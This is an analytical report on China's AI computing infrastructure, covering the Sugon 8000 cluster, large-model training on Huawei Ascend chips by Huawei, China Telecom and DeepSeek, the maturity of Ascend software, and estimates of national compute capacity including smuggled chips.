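Communication takes up 30% to 50% of the time in large-scale distributed training, according to research cited in the Global Times report *中国填补国产智算系统“关键空白”* (马, 2026). If a training step spends 40% of its time waiting for the network, doubling the speed of every chip shortens the step by only 30%. Li Bin, a senior vice-president at Sugon, told the newspaper that computing sets the upper limit of a system's performance and the network sets the lower limit.

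Congestion makes the waiting worse. Thousands of chips send data at once, and the switches have to distribute it over many parallel links. If two large transfers share a link while another is empty, both take twice as long, and every chip that needs the result has to wait. A bigger cluster has more links where this can happen.

*云化的智算中心万卡集群创新与实践* describes a domestic cluster that connects 18,432 accelerators with a modified form of Ethernet. It reports that traffic is balanced between links to within 10% and that the bandwidth for combining gradients exceeds 35 gigabytes per second. The paper concludes that the cluster can train models with hundreds of billions of parameters and may later handle trillions.

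Failures are probably a greater obstacle, because most training software stops the whole job when one part breaks. 陶 (2026), in *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号*, gives figures for Meta's training of Llama 3.1, which stopped 419 times in 54 days on 16,000 GPUs. The average is one interruption for about every 49,500 card-hours:

16,000 × 54 × 24 ÷ 419 ≈ 49,500

A single card would run for an average of 49,500 hours, or more than five years, before causing an interruption. The average time between interruptions in a cluster is that figure divided by the number of cards, so it is about five hours with 10,000 cards, 30 minutes with 100,000, and less than six minutes with the SuperCluster's 524,288.

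Suppose the software saves the state of the model every 10 minutes, and restarting takes another 10. Each interruption then wastes an average of 15 minutes, including five minutes of lost work. The cluster of 10,000 cards would lose about 5% of its time, which would just meet the 95% target in MIIT's list of technical tasks. The cluster of 100,000 would lose about 38%, and the SuperCluster would usually stop before it had saved anything.

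Saving every minute and restarting in one minute would bring the loss with 100,000 cards back down to 5%. More reliable parts would have the same effect. Sugon required every circuit board in its Zhengzhou machine to be ten times as reliable as those in general-purpose equipment, according to the People's Daily report *首个全国产10万卡人工智能超集群正式投用 “超级大脑”运转起来* (2026). The builders of the 18,432-card cluster instead halved the time it took to resume from a saved state.

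Meta's rate is only a rough guide to Chinese machines. In Li and colleagues' run across nine clusters, the least reliable cluster failed about once every 56,000 card-hours, assuming it ran the whole time. The other eight averaged several times as many card-hours between failures. Makers' availability figures are hard to use for estimating failure rates. Sugon advertises 99.99% long-term availability for scaleX. At Meta's rate, a job on all 10,240 of its cards would stop about every five hours, and 99.99% availability would allow less than two seconds of downtime per stop. The figure must therefore measure something other than uninterrupted training.

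Power and cooling also limit how tightly a builder can pack the chips. Sugon puts 640 accelerators in one scaleX cabinet, ten times as many as Huawei puts in an Atlas 950 cabinet, and cools them by immersing them in a fluorinated liquid. The liquid boils at about 50 degrees Celsius and the equipment runs at 80 to 90, so the heat turns the liquid to vapour, which carries the heat to a condenser and becomes liquid again. Li Bin says the steady temperature also makes the parts more reliable.

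This cooling method can support cabinets that draw about a megawatt, according to *国内首个十万卡AI超集群“曙光8000”来了* (陈, 2026). Shared among 640 cards, a megawatt is about 1.6 kilowatts per card, including the processors and other equipment around them. At that rate, 100,000 cards could draw up to about 160 megawatts. The actual load may be much lower, because this estimate is based on cooling capacity rather than measured power use. Sugon says cooling and other overheads add only 4% to the power that the computers use.

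The links also use a lot of power. A conventional version of Huawei's 4,096-chip Ascend 960 supernode would need 40,000 optical modules, or about ten per chip. Huawei instead places 5,500 larger optical units close to the chips, which saves over 550 kilowatts, or 134 watts per chip. For older data centres without liquid cooling, Huawei also sells an air-cooled supernode that fits into standard cabinets but holds at most 96 cards.

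### The Zhengzhou node

The core node of the National Supercomputing Internet in Zhengzhou began trial operation on 5 February 2026 with over 30,000 domestic accelerators and had 60,000 by 14 April, according to Xinhua's *China activates its largest scientific intelligent computing cluster* (2026). On 10 July Sugon announced that the 100,000-card cluster, called Sugon 8000, was complete and in use.

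Sugon designed the Sugon 8000 for both scientific computing and AI. Simulations of weather or aircraft often need 64-bit numbers, while language model training can use 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. Some centres have separate sections for the two kinds of work, but each accelerator in the Sugon 8000 can do both. This makes the machine easier to keep busy but probably less efficient for language models, because circuits for 64-bit arithmetic take up chip space that could otherwise serve lower precisions.

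Sugon did not give the whole cluster's speed in the announcements that state media covered. If the cluster's cards are as fast as those in scaleX, 100,000 of them would reach about 49 EFLOPS. That would match about 49,000 H100s if Sugon rated scaleX for 16-bit arithmetic, or half as many if it rated it for 8-bit.

The network, scaleFabric, may be the most important part of the project. It is China's first home-grown high-speed network designed from the start for remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a network card reads or writes another machine's memory without involving its processor. *China launches largest AI4S computing cluster with 60,000 chips* (Ma, 2026) reports that only a few foreign companies had this technology before. Sugon designed scaleFabric to match NDR, the 400-gigabit generation of Nvidia's InfiniBand. Each connection carries 400 gigabits per second, and Sugon reports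 an end-to-end delay of 0.9 microseconds and says one network can connect over 110,000 cards. In scaleX, it connects 16 cabinets of 640 cards each.

State media have described the cluster's status inconsistently. Xinhua reported on 10 July that Sugon 8000 was in use, but in October Wang and Ma (2026) wrote in *China unveils first 100,000-card AI supercluster hardware, showcases 10 frontier research applications* that the "physical system" had made its debut and was "capable of supporting" over 100,000 cards. A cluster could have that capacity without containing that many cards.

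The October event was a national conference on high-performance computing, so the "debut" was probably an exhibition of the hardware. Sugon had already exhibited the system in Shanghai in July. The complete machine weighs 1,500 tonnes and contains over 1,600 kilometres of cable, so Sugon is unlikely to have moved it to a conference. By July, a China Securities Journal reporter had also seen rows of cabinets in Zhengzhou with the liquid boiling around the chips, which is direct evidence that a large machine was running there.

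The figure of 100,000 cards comes from Sugon, and the reporter didn't count them. It is roughly consistent with totals for the whole supercomputing network, which Ma put at over 200,000 GPUs in April and People's Daily put at 250,000 in July. Adding 40,000 cards in Zhengzhou would account for most of that increase, though both totals are rounded and may also come from Sugon or its partners. Together, these figures suggest that the node had tens of thousands of working cards by July, and probably close to 100,000, but nobody outside the project has published a count.

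People's Daily reported that the cluster ran at full load in its first week and processed an average of over 150,000 jobs a day. If all 100,000 cards were busy around the clock, the average job took 16 card-hours. DeepSeek-V3's training took about 170,000 times as much. The average could include a few large jobs, but most users must have been running small ones. The network gives new users 200 free card-hours, and its 1.4 million registered users include secondary-school students.

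The largest demonstrations have been scientific. By July, more than 70 applications had run on 10,000 cards or more, including simulations of protein folding, a body of water with a trillion atoms, and turbulence on a grid of 100 trillion cells. By October, over 20 applications had run on the full system, according to Wang and Ma. The ten that Sugon presented at the conference came from fields such as meteorology, crop breeding and energy exploration.

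In July Li Bin said it was "rather regrettable" that no large model could yet run on 100,000 cards. He said that engineering problems remained and that even with that many cards, a model's performance would be hard to improve. However, leading Chinese developers had completed full pre-training runs on the machine at the 10,000-card scale.

Training is harder to spread over a large machine than many simulations are, because all the copies of a model have to combine their gradients at every step. In those simulations, each chip works on one region of space and exchanges data mainly with the chips that handle neighbouring regions. Adding cards also leaves each one with less work per training step. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on at most 94.4 million tokens per step, which would be 9,440 tokens per card on 10,000 cards but only 944 on 100,000. The cards would then spend less time computing between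 exchanges. A developer can enlarge the batch only so far to make up for this, because beyond a certain size extra text in each step improves the model little.

Inference doesn't have this problem. Li Bin estimates that the whole cluster could handle 5% to 10% of China's demand for tokens. Demand was 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, so each card would have to process about 800 to 1,600 tokens per second. Huawei's engineers got similar speeds from the 910C, so the estimate is plausible if Sugon's cards are not much slower.

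Sugon has started work on a second 100,000-card system with the AI for Science Institute in Beijing. Moore Threads and JD Cloud announced a 100,000-GPU cluster in September 2026, two days after MIIT's new five-year plan called for more clusters with 10,000 or 100,000 cards, according to Global Times' *Chinese firms plan to build 100,000-GPU AI cluster* (2026). Moore Threads says it has already deployed tens of thousands of its GPUs on a single network and trained models on its systems. Its cluster with JD will serve both JD's JoyAI models and outside customers, so a single training run may get only part of it.

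## Which models have been trained on domestic chips, and what did it take?

Huawei and China Telecom have both pre-trained language models with more than 100 billion parameters on Huawei's Ascend chips. One of these runs used about as much computation as the pre-training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so domestic chips can evidently handle pre-training at that scale. But the runs required models designed to suit the chips and a great deal of hand-written code, and another of them was far slower per chip than DeepSeek's training on Nvidia hardware. Up to late 2026, DeepSeek had used Ascend chips mainly for inference, though it reportedly plans to pre-train its next model on them.

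Pre-training is the hardest test of a chip because thousands of chips must work in sync for weeks or months. Post-training also changes the model's parameters but is usually much shorter. Inference needs only the forward pass, and a fault spoils some answers but leaves the model unchanged. The table grades the best-documented cases by what developers did on domestic chips.

| Model | Parameters (active) | Domestic chips | Work done on them | Who reports it |
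|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra | 135 billion (all) | 8,192 Ascend | Pre-training and post-training | Huawei |
| Pangu Ultra MoE | 718 billion (39 billion) | About 6,000 Ascend | Pre-training and post-training | Huawei |
| TeleChat3-MoE series | 105 billion to over 1 trillion | Thousands of Ascend | Training from start to finish | China Telecom and Huawei |
| A model in the TeleChat and Xing4 line | 285 billion (17 billion) | 8,192 Ascend 910C | Pre-training | China Telecom |
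| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion (49 billion) | At least 1,000 Ascend 910C | Post-training | Shenzhen government |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | – | Ascend 950DT | Inference | DeepSeek |

Huawei sells the chips and China Telecom rents out computing on them, so both benefit from good results. Their technical reports are still the best evidence because they contain enough detail to check some of the claims.

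### Pangu Ultra

Pangu Ultra is a dense model, not a mixture of experts. Huawei's Pangu team writes in *Pangu Ultra* (2025) that it pre-trained the model on 13.2 trillion tokens, using 8,192 Ascend chips with 64 gigabytes of memory each. The usual formula gives the training compute:

6 × 1.35 × 10¹¹ × 1.32 × 10¹³ ≈ 1.07 × 10²⁵ operations

That is three times as much as DeepSeek-V3's pre-training and slightly more than DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. The team reports a utilisation of over 52%.

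To get there, the engineers first had to reduce the time that chips spent waiting for one another. They split each layer across the eight chips of a server, where the links are fastest, and divided the layers into eight pipeline stages on different servers. This made 128 copies of the model. In a pipeline, the last stage has nothing to do until the first piece of the batch reaches it, and the first stage later waits for the last piece to come back. With p stages and n pieces, the idle share is:

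(p − 1) ÷ (p − 1 + n)

For most of the run, a batch contained 2,048 texts, or 16 for each copy of the model. With eight stages, the chips would have been idle about 30% of the time (7 ÷ (7 + 16)). A larger cluster increases this share because the same batch is split among more copies.

To reduce the idle time, the team gave each chip six small slices of the model instead of one large one, so each text passes through the eight stages six times. Each wait is a sixth as long, and the idle share falls to 7 ÷ (7 + 6 × 16), or 6.8%, but data has to move between servers more often. The smaller slices and some further balancing of the stages brought utilisation to about 43%.

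Most of the remaining gain came from rewriting kernels, the pieces of code that carry out operations on the chip. One new kernel divides a matrix multiplication into small parts and sends each finished part to other chips while it computes the next. Another speeds up attention when a training sequence contains several unrelated documents. A mask stops the model from relating words in one document to words in another. A full mask for a 128,000-token sequence would have over 16 billion entries, so Huawei's kernel reuses a 2,048 by 2,048 template instead. Together, the changes made training about a fifth faster.

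The team also worried about loss spikes, sudden jumps in the model's error that can do lasting damage. Very deep models are prone to them, and Pangu Ultra has 94 layers. In a trial with a 13-billion-parameter model, the standard design produced spikes, but a version that rescaled each layer's output according to the model's depth did not. The full run had no spikes either. The fix would work on any chip, but such a long run without spikes is also some evidence that undetected hardware faults weren't corrupting the arithmetic.

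After post-training, Pangu Ultra scored 80.8% on the AIME 2024 mathematics test, one point above DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3. Huawei's scores for the model before post-training are harder to interpret. On one reading test it scored 97.0, against 51.3 for DeepSeek-V3, and on another it scored 61.0, against 89.0 for V3. Such large gaps in opposite directions probably reflect test formats or training data more than general ability.

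The utilisation is high partly because the model is dense, so it has no experts to send tokens between. But it needs more than three and a half times as much arithmetic per token as DeepSeek-V3.

### Fitting a mixture of experts to the chip

Huawei's second model has the sparse design that most large Chinese developers prefer, and its training used the chips less efficiently than the first model's did. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports an initial utilisation of 18.9% on about 4,000 Ascend chips, and later 30.0% on about 6,000.

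The team chose the model's architecture to suit the hardware. It first trained small models of about 20 billion parameters, which learned clearly better with 256 experts per layer than with 64 or 128, but hardly improved further with 512. A simulator then estimated the speed of about 10,000 possible designs from the chip's speed on individual operations and the communication time. It predicted 15.5 seconds for a training step that later took 17.2, but the error was similar in a much smaller test, so the ranking of designs was probably sound.

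The chosen design has 61 layers and represents each token internally with 7,680 numbers. It has as many layers and experts as DeepSeek-V3, but its layers are 7% wider. In simulation, it trained nearly 15% faster than a version with 66 layers. Doubling a layer's width roughly quadruples the arithmetic in its matrices but only doubles the data passed between layers. The Ascend chips in this cluster were fast at arithmetic relative to their memory and network speed, so a wide, shallow model kept them busier.

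The chip's matrix unit multiplies blocks of 16 by 16, so the team made the model's dimensions multiples of 256, which still divide into whole blocks after the software splits them across chips. The 256 experts also divide evenly among 32 chips, eight to each.

Expert placement was a harder problem, because the model's routing determines where tokens go. If one expert receives too many tokens, its chip falls behind and the others wait. Some developers cap each expert's load and let the surplus tokens skip it. Huawei tried a cap of 1.5 times the even share. About 6% of tokens skipped an expert in the small model, which learned noticeably worse, and about 8% did in the 718-billion-parameter model.

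The team therefore kept every token and moved the experts instead. A planning program forecasts each expert's load from recent steps and looks for an arrangement that gives every chip a similar total load. Before the next forward pass, the software swaps experts between chips, but only in layers where the imbalance has grown. This removed 80% to 90% of the imbalance between chips and raised utilisation by about a tenth.

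The engineers also changed the route tokens take. Each token goes to eight experts, so up to eight copies of it may have to cross the slow network between servers. In Huawei's scheme, the software first sends each token to three other servers, and each of these passes it on to the right experts over its fast internal links. The team overlapped 95% of the communication time with computation.

The chips also had too little memory to keep all the intermediate results from the forward pass that the backward pass uses. Training software often discards all of a layer's results and recalculates them later, which slows training. Huawei's team discarded only the results that were quick to recalculate. It moved some of the slower ones to the server's main memory and fetched them back shortly before the backward pass used them.

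| Change, added in this order | Total gain over the starting point | Utilisation this implies |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | 18.9% |
| Selective recalculation and swapping | 15.8% | 21.9% |
| Communication during computing | 28.6% | 24.3% |
| Faster instructions from the server's processors | 49.2% | 28.2% |
| Combined kernels | 58.7% | 30.0% |

The third change helped as much as any other. It addressed a bottleneck in the general-purpose processors in each server, which send instructions to the accelerators and had been too slow to keep them busy.

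Pangu Ultra MoE's final training speed was 1.46 million tokens per second. At that rate, the 14.8 trillion tokens of DeepSeek-V3's pre-training would take 117 days, or about 17 million chip-hours. DeepSeek used 2.7 million chip-hours on its H800s. Adjusting for the roughly 5% more arithmetic that Pangu Ultra MoE does per token, an H800 did about six times as much work per hour as one of Huawei's chips. Part of the difference comes from DeepSeek's use of 8-bit arithmetic and part from the H800's higher rated speed.

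This comparison is safer than the utilisation figure. By the usual formula, each Ascend chip did about 57 TFLOPS of useful arithmetic, so 30% utilisation would imply a chip rated at only 190 TFLOPS. A single die of the later Ascend 910C is rated at 376 TFLOPS. Huawei may have used lower-rated chips or counted operations that the formula leaves out.

The finished model roughly matched DeepSeek-R1 in Huawei's tests. It scored 81.3% on AIME 2024, against 79.8% for R1, and 64.3% on a programming test, against R1's 65.9%.

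### China Telecom and the less documented cases

China Telecom has also trained models on Ascend chips, with Huawei's help on at least some of the work. It trained an early version of its TeleChat model on 640 Nvidia A100s. The *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) describes how it trained the next generation on a cluster of up to about 8,000 Ascend chips at its cloud company's computing centre in Shanghai. Each chip had a 200-gigabit-per-second network link, as in Pangu Ultra's cluster.

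The next series used a mixture of experts, and its largest model had more than a trillion parameters. Engineers from China Telecom and Huawei write in the *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025) that they trained the series on Ascend chips from start to finish, and that in clusters of several thousand chips, training speed rose almost in proportion to the number of chips.

Much of their report is about checking that the chips calculate correctly. A faulty kernel may return slightly wrong numbers without crashing, and the model then learns a little worse with no visible cause. The engineers therefore tested individual operations as well as whole training runs, and checked that results stayed consistent across different hardware and different ways of dividing the model.

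China Telecom's most recent model trained on domestic chips, from November 2026, has 285 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) reports that it was pre-trained on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs, which have a combined 16-bit rating of about 6.2 EFLOPS. At 30% utilisation, such a cluster could pre-train DeepSeek-V4-Pro in about two months. The training framework, Huawei's MindSpore, was also domestic.

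China Telecom's team faced two of the same problems as Pangu Ultra MoE's developers. It measured how a shallower network with wider experts affects speed, and it reserved specific processor cores in each server for issuing instructions to the accelerators. Developers evidently still have to design the model around the hardware, even with newer chips and faster links.

Other companies' claims are difficult to assess because they don't include the models' names, sizes or number of training tokens. They could refer to anything from a brief trial to a leading model. The chip designer Moore Threads says developers have used its systems to train foundation models, models for robots and "world models", which simulate physical surroundings, according to Global Times. Sugon says leading developers have completed pre-training runs on 10,000 of its cards in Zhengzhou.

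### Post-training DeepSeek's largest model

In June 2026 a team in Shenzhen announced that it had post-trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. The cluster had at least 1,000 chips, according to a Shenzhen government social media post cited in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026). Huawei worked with the Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data, Harbin Institute of Technology's Shenzhen campus and the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, and DeepSeek was not listed as a partner.

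The team used "full-parameter" training, which adjusts all 1.6 trillion of the model's parameters. Many developers save memory by leaving a model unchanged and training a small set of added parameters. Full training commonly needs about 16 bytes per parameter to hold the parameter, its gradient, a more precise copy and the running averages that guide each adjustment. For this model, that would be 25.6 terabytes, the entire memory of 200 Ascend 910Cs, before counting intermediate results.

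The run was therefore a serious test of memory and communication, but repeating V4-Pro's pre-training on 1,000 of these chips would take more than 16 months at 30% utilisation. The financial news site 东方财富网's *国芯训练国模！DeepSeek下一代大模型计划用昇腾芯片训练* (2026), which carries a report from the news agency Cailianshe, also stresses that the project involved no pre-training. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a technical report on post-training the whole V4 family on an Ascend supernode, followed in July.

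### The software between the model and the chip

Most developers write their models in PyTorch, an open-source framework that developed alongside Nvidia's chips. To run such a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, they need torch_npu, an add-on that matches each PyTorch operation to a kernel in CANN, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA. CANN also includes a compiler, a runtime that starts work on the chip, and HCCL, a library for exchanges between chips such as combining gradients. In *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, Yu (2026) describes these layers and his experience using them.

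Engineers still write many of the important kernels by hand. An Ascend core has one unit for multiplying matrices, another for simpler operations on lists of numbers, and a third that moves data between memories. A good kernel keeps all three busy. It may also combine several operations so that intermediate results stay on the chip instead of going out to memory and back.

On Nvidia chips, a compiler can generate many such combinations automatically while a program runs. The Ascend inference software that Yu used had no equivalent. Its kernels either came from Huawei's library or were compiled in advance, and any operations these didn't cover ran one at a time, which is slower. So each time a developer invents a new kind of attention, someone has to write new Ascend code before the model runs well.

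Huawei has tried to make it easier to move from CUDA to its chips. Wccftech reports that CANN Next, a major software upgrade that accompanied the Ascend 950PR, lets programmers organise work much as they would in CUDA. It offers close replacements for the parts of CUDA programs but doesn't translate existing programs. Reuters, quoted by Wccftech, reported that Chinese technology companies planned to use the 950PR more widely than earlier chips, partly because of this compatibility.

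### Broken or mature?

Yu, a researcher at the Chinese University of Hong Kong in Shenzhen, ran two versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a smaller relative of V4-Pro, on a single machine with 16 Ascend 910 chips. One version graded the answers of 20 other language models, and the other answered questions about images. Both eventually worked, and the image model scored at least as well as a reference version on standard tests.

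Before that, Yu had to make 12 changes to the source code of the Ascend version of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. Some of the errors caused crashes, but a more dangerous one let the model keep running with wrong output. It appeared when he divided the image model into two pipeline stages, because the software merged several streams of data at the boundary and then made identical copies of the result. The developers had tested text models with a single stage, where this could not happen.

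Under sustained load, the chips also stopped at intervals with errors about invalid memory addresses. The errors came from inside compiled kernels, and Yu could not trace their cause. He added a program that checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it when necessary. To keep results correct, he also switched off several features that would have made the models faster.

The grading service had surprisingly little capacity and worked best with about four streams of requests at a time. With six, the queue grew, more requests failed, total output fell and each stream slowed to about a fifth of its previous speed.

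Yu's study concerns inference, but the same faults would matter more in training, which also uses CANN and its kernels. A crash that interrupts one server's answers during inference could stop thousands of chips during training. A wrong result in one training step also becomes part of the model, which helps to explain why China Telecom and Huawei put so much work into checking numerical accuracy.

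Yu notes that he tested only one machine and one line of software versions, with models that use the least mature features, and he expects later releases to fix several of the faults. New models can cause trouble on foreign chips too. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that Nvidia's own inference software, TensorRT-LLM, did not work well with DeepSeek V4 at first, and its staff had to repair part of the code. AMD's software also had problems. Developers on Nvidia hardware, however, could use other well-established programs.

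On 30 September 2026 DeepSeek released Ascend versions of its own tools, which supply much of what an ordinary Ascend user lacks. They include kernels for matrix multiplication and attention, a library that moves tokens between experts, and support for TileLang, a language for writing kernels. Huawei gave TileLang access to the chip's low-level instructions. According to 东方财富网, the released tools match one for one those DeepSeek had already published for Nvidia chips. They cover functions that both training and inference need, so the release was also a step towards training.

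Three weeks later, Shan and Patel (2026) called Huawei's ecosystem "already mature and well developed" in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, a SemiAnalysis article. They had measured the computing and memory performance of an Ascend 950PR and examined DeepSeek's kernels. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, or even 2027.

Shan and Patel's findings contradict Yu's less than they seem to, because he used an older generation of chips with general-purpose software, while they looked at the new generation running code from one of the world's most skilled groups of kernel programmers. A small company that wants to serve or train an unusual model is still likely to meet some of Yu's problems, but one that uses a DeepSeek model can now start from DeepSeek's work.

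Shan and Patel's judgement is also stronger for inference than for training. They write that Huawei and DeepSeek each supply what the other lacks, because Huawei, despite its Pangu models, has no leading laboratory of its own to prove what its chips can do, and DeepSeek has the models but cannot buy enough computing power.

DeepSeek's own service is the best evidence on inference. On 20 October, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the software that runs its models for users, with support for both Nvidia and Huawei chips (TechNode, *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips*, 2026). On 1 December, it released the code it uses in production on Huawei's Ascend chips. This version already serves large numbers of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash users on Ascend 950 chips, according to Chu's *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (2026).

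DeepSeek also published operating figures. With an average input of 98,000 tokens, the median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, and answers arrived at 138 tokens per second, according to 钛媒体's *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码*. Each card earned 118 yuan per hour at off-peak prices. An Nvidia H100 rented for about 16 yuan an hour around Beijing in November, so a well-used Ascend card can apparently earn several times an H100's rent. But that revenue also has to cover all of DeepSeek's other costs.

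These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that Ascend software is generally unfit for use, but they come from one company's model, after that company had rewritten the critical parts of the software.

### DeepSeek as the test case

DeepSeek's models have run on Huawei's Ascend chips since soon after they became famous. Huawei and DeepSeek set up and tested more than 3,000 of the chips within a few days over the Lunar New Year holiday of 2025, according to 东方财富网, which cites a book on Ascend by Fang Xingdong of Zhejiang University. The chips served V3 and R1 from a Huawei data centre in Guizhou.

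In August 2025 the Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that DeepSeek had tried to train R1's successor, R2, on Huawei's Ascend chips after encouragement from the authorities. According to the report, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a successful run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend for inference.

The Pangu team published its 718-billion-parameter model in the same year, so the hardware could train a model of that size. One likely difference is that Huawei designed its model around the chip, while DeepSeek had designed its methods around Nvidia's. DeepSeek-V3, for example, did much of its training arithmetic in 8-bit floating-point numbers, which the Ascend 910C does not support. DeepSeek would have had to give up the efficiency of 8-bit arithmetic, rewrite its kernels and debug them while competitors were releasing models.

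Huawei's chips could run DeepSeek V4 within hours of its release in April 2026. Chow and Chen report in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model* that DeepSeek still expected limited capacity until Ascend 950PR supernodes shipped in large numbers in the second half of the year. Chip supply, rather than compatibility, had become the main constraint on inference.

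In November, Cailianshe reported that DeepSeek intended to pre-train its next model, V5, on Ascend, citing several people in the supply chain. Li (2026) adds in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* that the Ascend 950 would be the "core training hardware". TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) credits STAR Market Daily, which belongs to Cailianshe, so at least two of the accounts probably rely on the same reporting.

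The timing is plausible. Epoch AI, a research institute, lists the 950DT, the training version, for the last quarter of 2026. The chip supports 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, which removes one of the likely obstacles to training R2 on Ascend. DeepSeek also now has its own kernels for the 950 generation.

A large run would still need many chips. Suppose V5 takes five times as much computing as V4-Pro, or about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and DeepSeek wants to finish pre-training in 90 days. If each 950DT delivers 17% of its 8-bit rating, the share DeepSeek achieved with V3 on Nvidia chips, the company would need about 38,000 of them, or 76,000 at half that efficiency. Both figures are far above the 8,192 chips used in Huawei's and China Telecom's largest documented runs, so DeepSeek would have to solve problems of scale as well as software.

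Cailianshe describes V5 as the first real answer to whether a top Chinese model can complete pre-training on domestic chips. That may undervalue the Pangu and TeleChat runs, but DeepSeek's account would be more convincing because it doesn't sell Ascend chips and can compare them with the Nvidia chips it has trained on for years. Even a successful V5 might not be developed entirely on domestic chips, since the term "core" hardware doesn't rule out using Nvidia chips for experiments before the main run or for post-training.

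## How much AI computing does China have, and what limits it?

By the industry ministry's count, China had 2,592 EFLOPS of AI computing capacity at the end of September 2026, equal to the rated speed of about 2.6 million Nvidia H100s. Chip counts from outside China seem to give a much lower total, mostly because they leave out smuggled chips and the smaller Chinese makers. China probably has between 5% and 10% of the world's AI computing, depending on which chips count as its own. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) was the main limit on Huawei's output in 2026, and the speed of each chip is likely to matter more by 2028.

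### The official count

Almost every quarter, officials publish a new total for "intelligent computing", the capacity suited to AI. The table converts each total into H100-equivalents, using the H100's 16-bit rating of 0.989 PFLOPS.

| Date | Capacity (EFLOPS) | Added since the previous date | Millions of H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | – | 0.80 |
| September 2025 | about 1,054 | 266 | 1.07 |
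| December 2025 | 1,590 | 536 | 1.61 |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 292 | 1.90 |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 303 | 2.21 |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 407 | 2.62 |

The first figure comes from 中国信通院 (CAICT), the December figure from CCPIT, and the next two from Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026) and from Xinhua. Zhou and Zhao (2026), in *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS*, report the latest total of 2,592 EFLOPS and annual growth of 146%, which implies about 1,054 EFLOPS a year earlier. They don't state the numerical precision, but the total continues a series that officials have reported at 16 bits.

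China's official total rose by a suspiciously large amount in the last quarter of 2025, equivalent to about 540,000 H100s. Huawei, the country's largest maker of AI chips, produced about 530,000 H100-equivalents in the whole year, according to *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), the guide to Epoch AI's sales database. Data centres may have switched on a backlog of chips, but officials probably also began to count machines they had missed before. The research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur had forecast 1,037 EFLOPS for 2025, as Gu reported early that year. The official total had reached that level by September and ended the year more than 50% above it.

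China had 42 clusters of at least 10,000 cards at the end of 2025. If each had exactly 10,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs, they would have supplied 316 EFLOPS, a fifth of the national total. Some clusters were certainly larger, but many cards were slower than a 910C, so much of the country's capacity was probably in smaller clusters. The planners' national trial platform could schedule only 110 EFLOPS, or 7% of the total, according to CCPIT.

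### Counting the chips

Another way to estimate China's AI computing is to count the chips that makers have sold, rather than add up what data centres report. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. It also estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total. This implies a world total of about 20 million, of which Chinese companies owned just over 1 million. The official figure for the same date is 1.6 million.

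Epoch's count covers only the Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that customers in mainland China bought. It leaves out smuggled chips, chips from other Chinese makers, and foreign machines that Chinese companies rent. In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, ChinaTalk tried to include all of these and estimated a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

| Source of computing | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
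|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 463,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled imports | 452,000 | 193,500–1.35 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Machines rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The number of chips is a poor guide to the amount of computing. China legally imported almost 1.5 million H20s, a chip that Nvidia slowed down to meet US export rules, but together they provide only 224,000 H100-equivalents. H20s are more useful for answering users' questions than this total suggests, because they have fast memory. Nine Chinese makers other than Huawei had sold about 1.2 million chips, which together provide only 204,000 H100-equivalents. Alibaba's chip business, T-Head, sold 470,000 of them, the most of the nine.

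The smuggling estimate is much less certain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses two methods. The first starts with court cases and press reports, which describe diverted or missing chips totaling nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch reduces this number to allow for false or overstated allegations, then raises it to 530,000, assuming that only about a quarter of smuggling comes to light. The second method multiplies the likely number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells, which gives 700,000. The combined median is 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

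Trade statistics provide some independent evidence of chip smuggling. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the largest court case, $3 billion of smuggled chips would be about 170,000 H100-equivalents, so this route alone could account for a quarter of Epoch's median estimate.

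In the second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nick Corvino worked backwards from demand and also arrived at 2.8 million H100-equivalents. He estimated that chatbots, business software, recommendation systems and other uses keep 237,000 running around the clock. Assuming that installed inference chips are busy 55% of the time, he calculated that China needs 431,000 for inference, and he added 128,000 for training. He then divided the total, 558,000 after rounding, by 20%, his estimate of the share of China's chips working at any moment.

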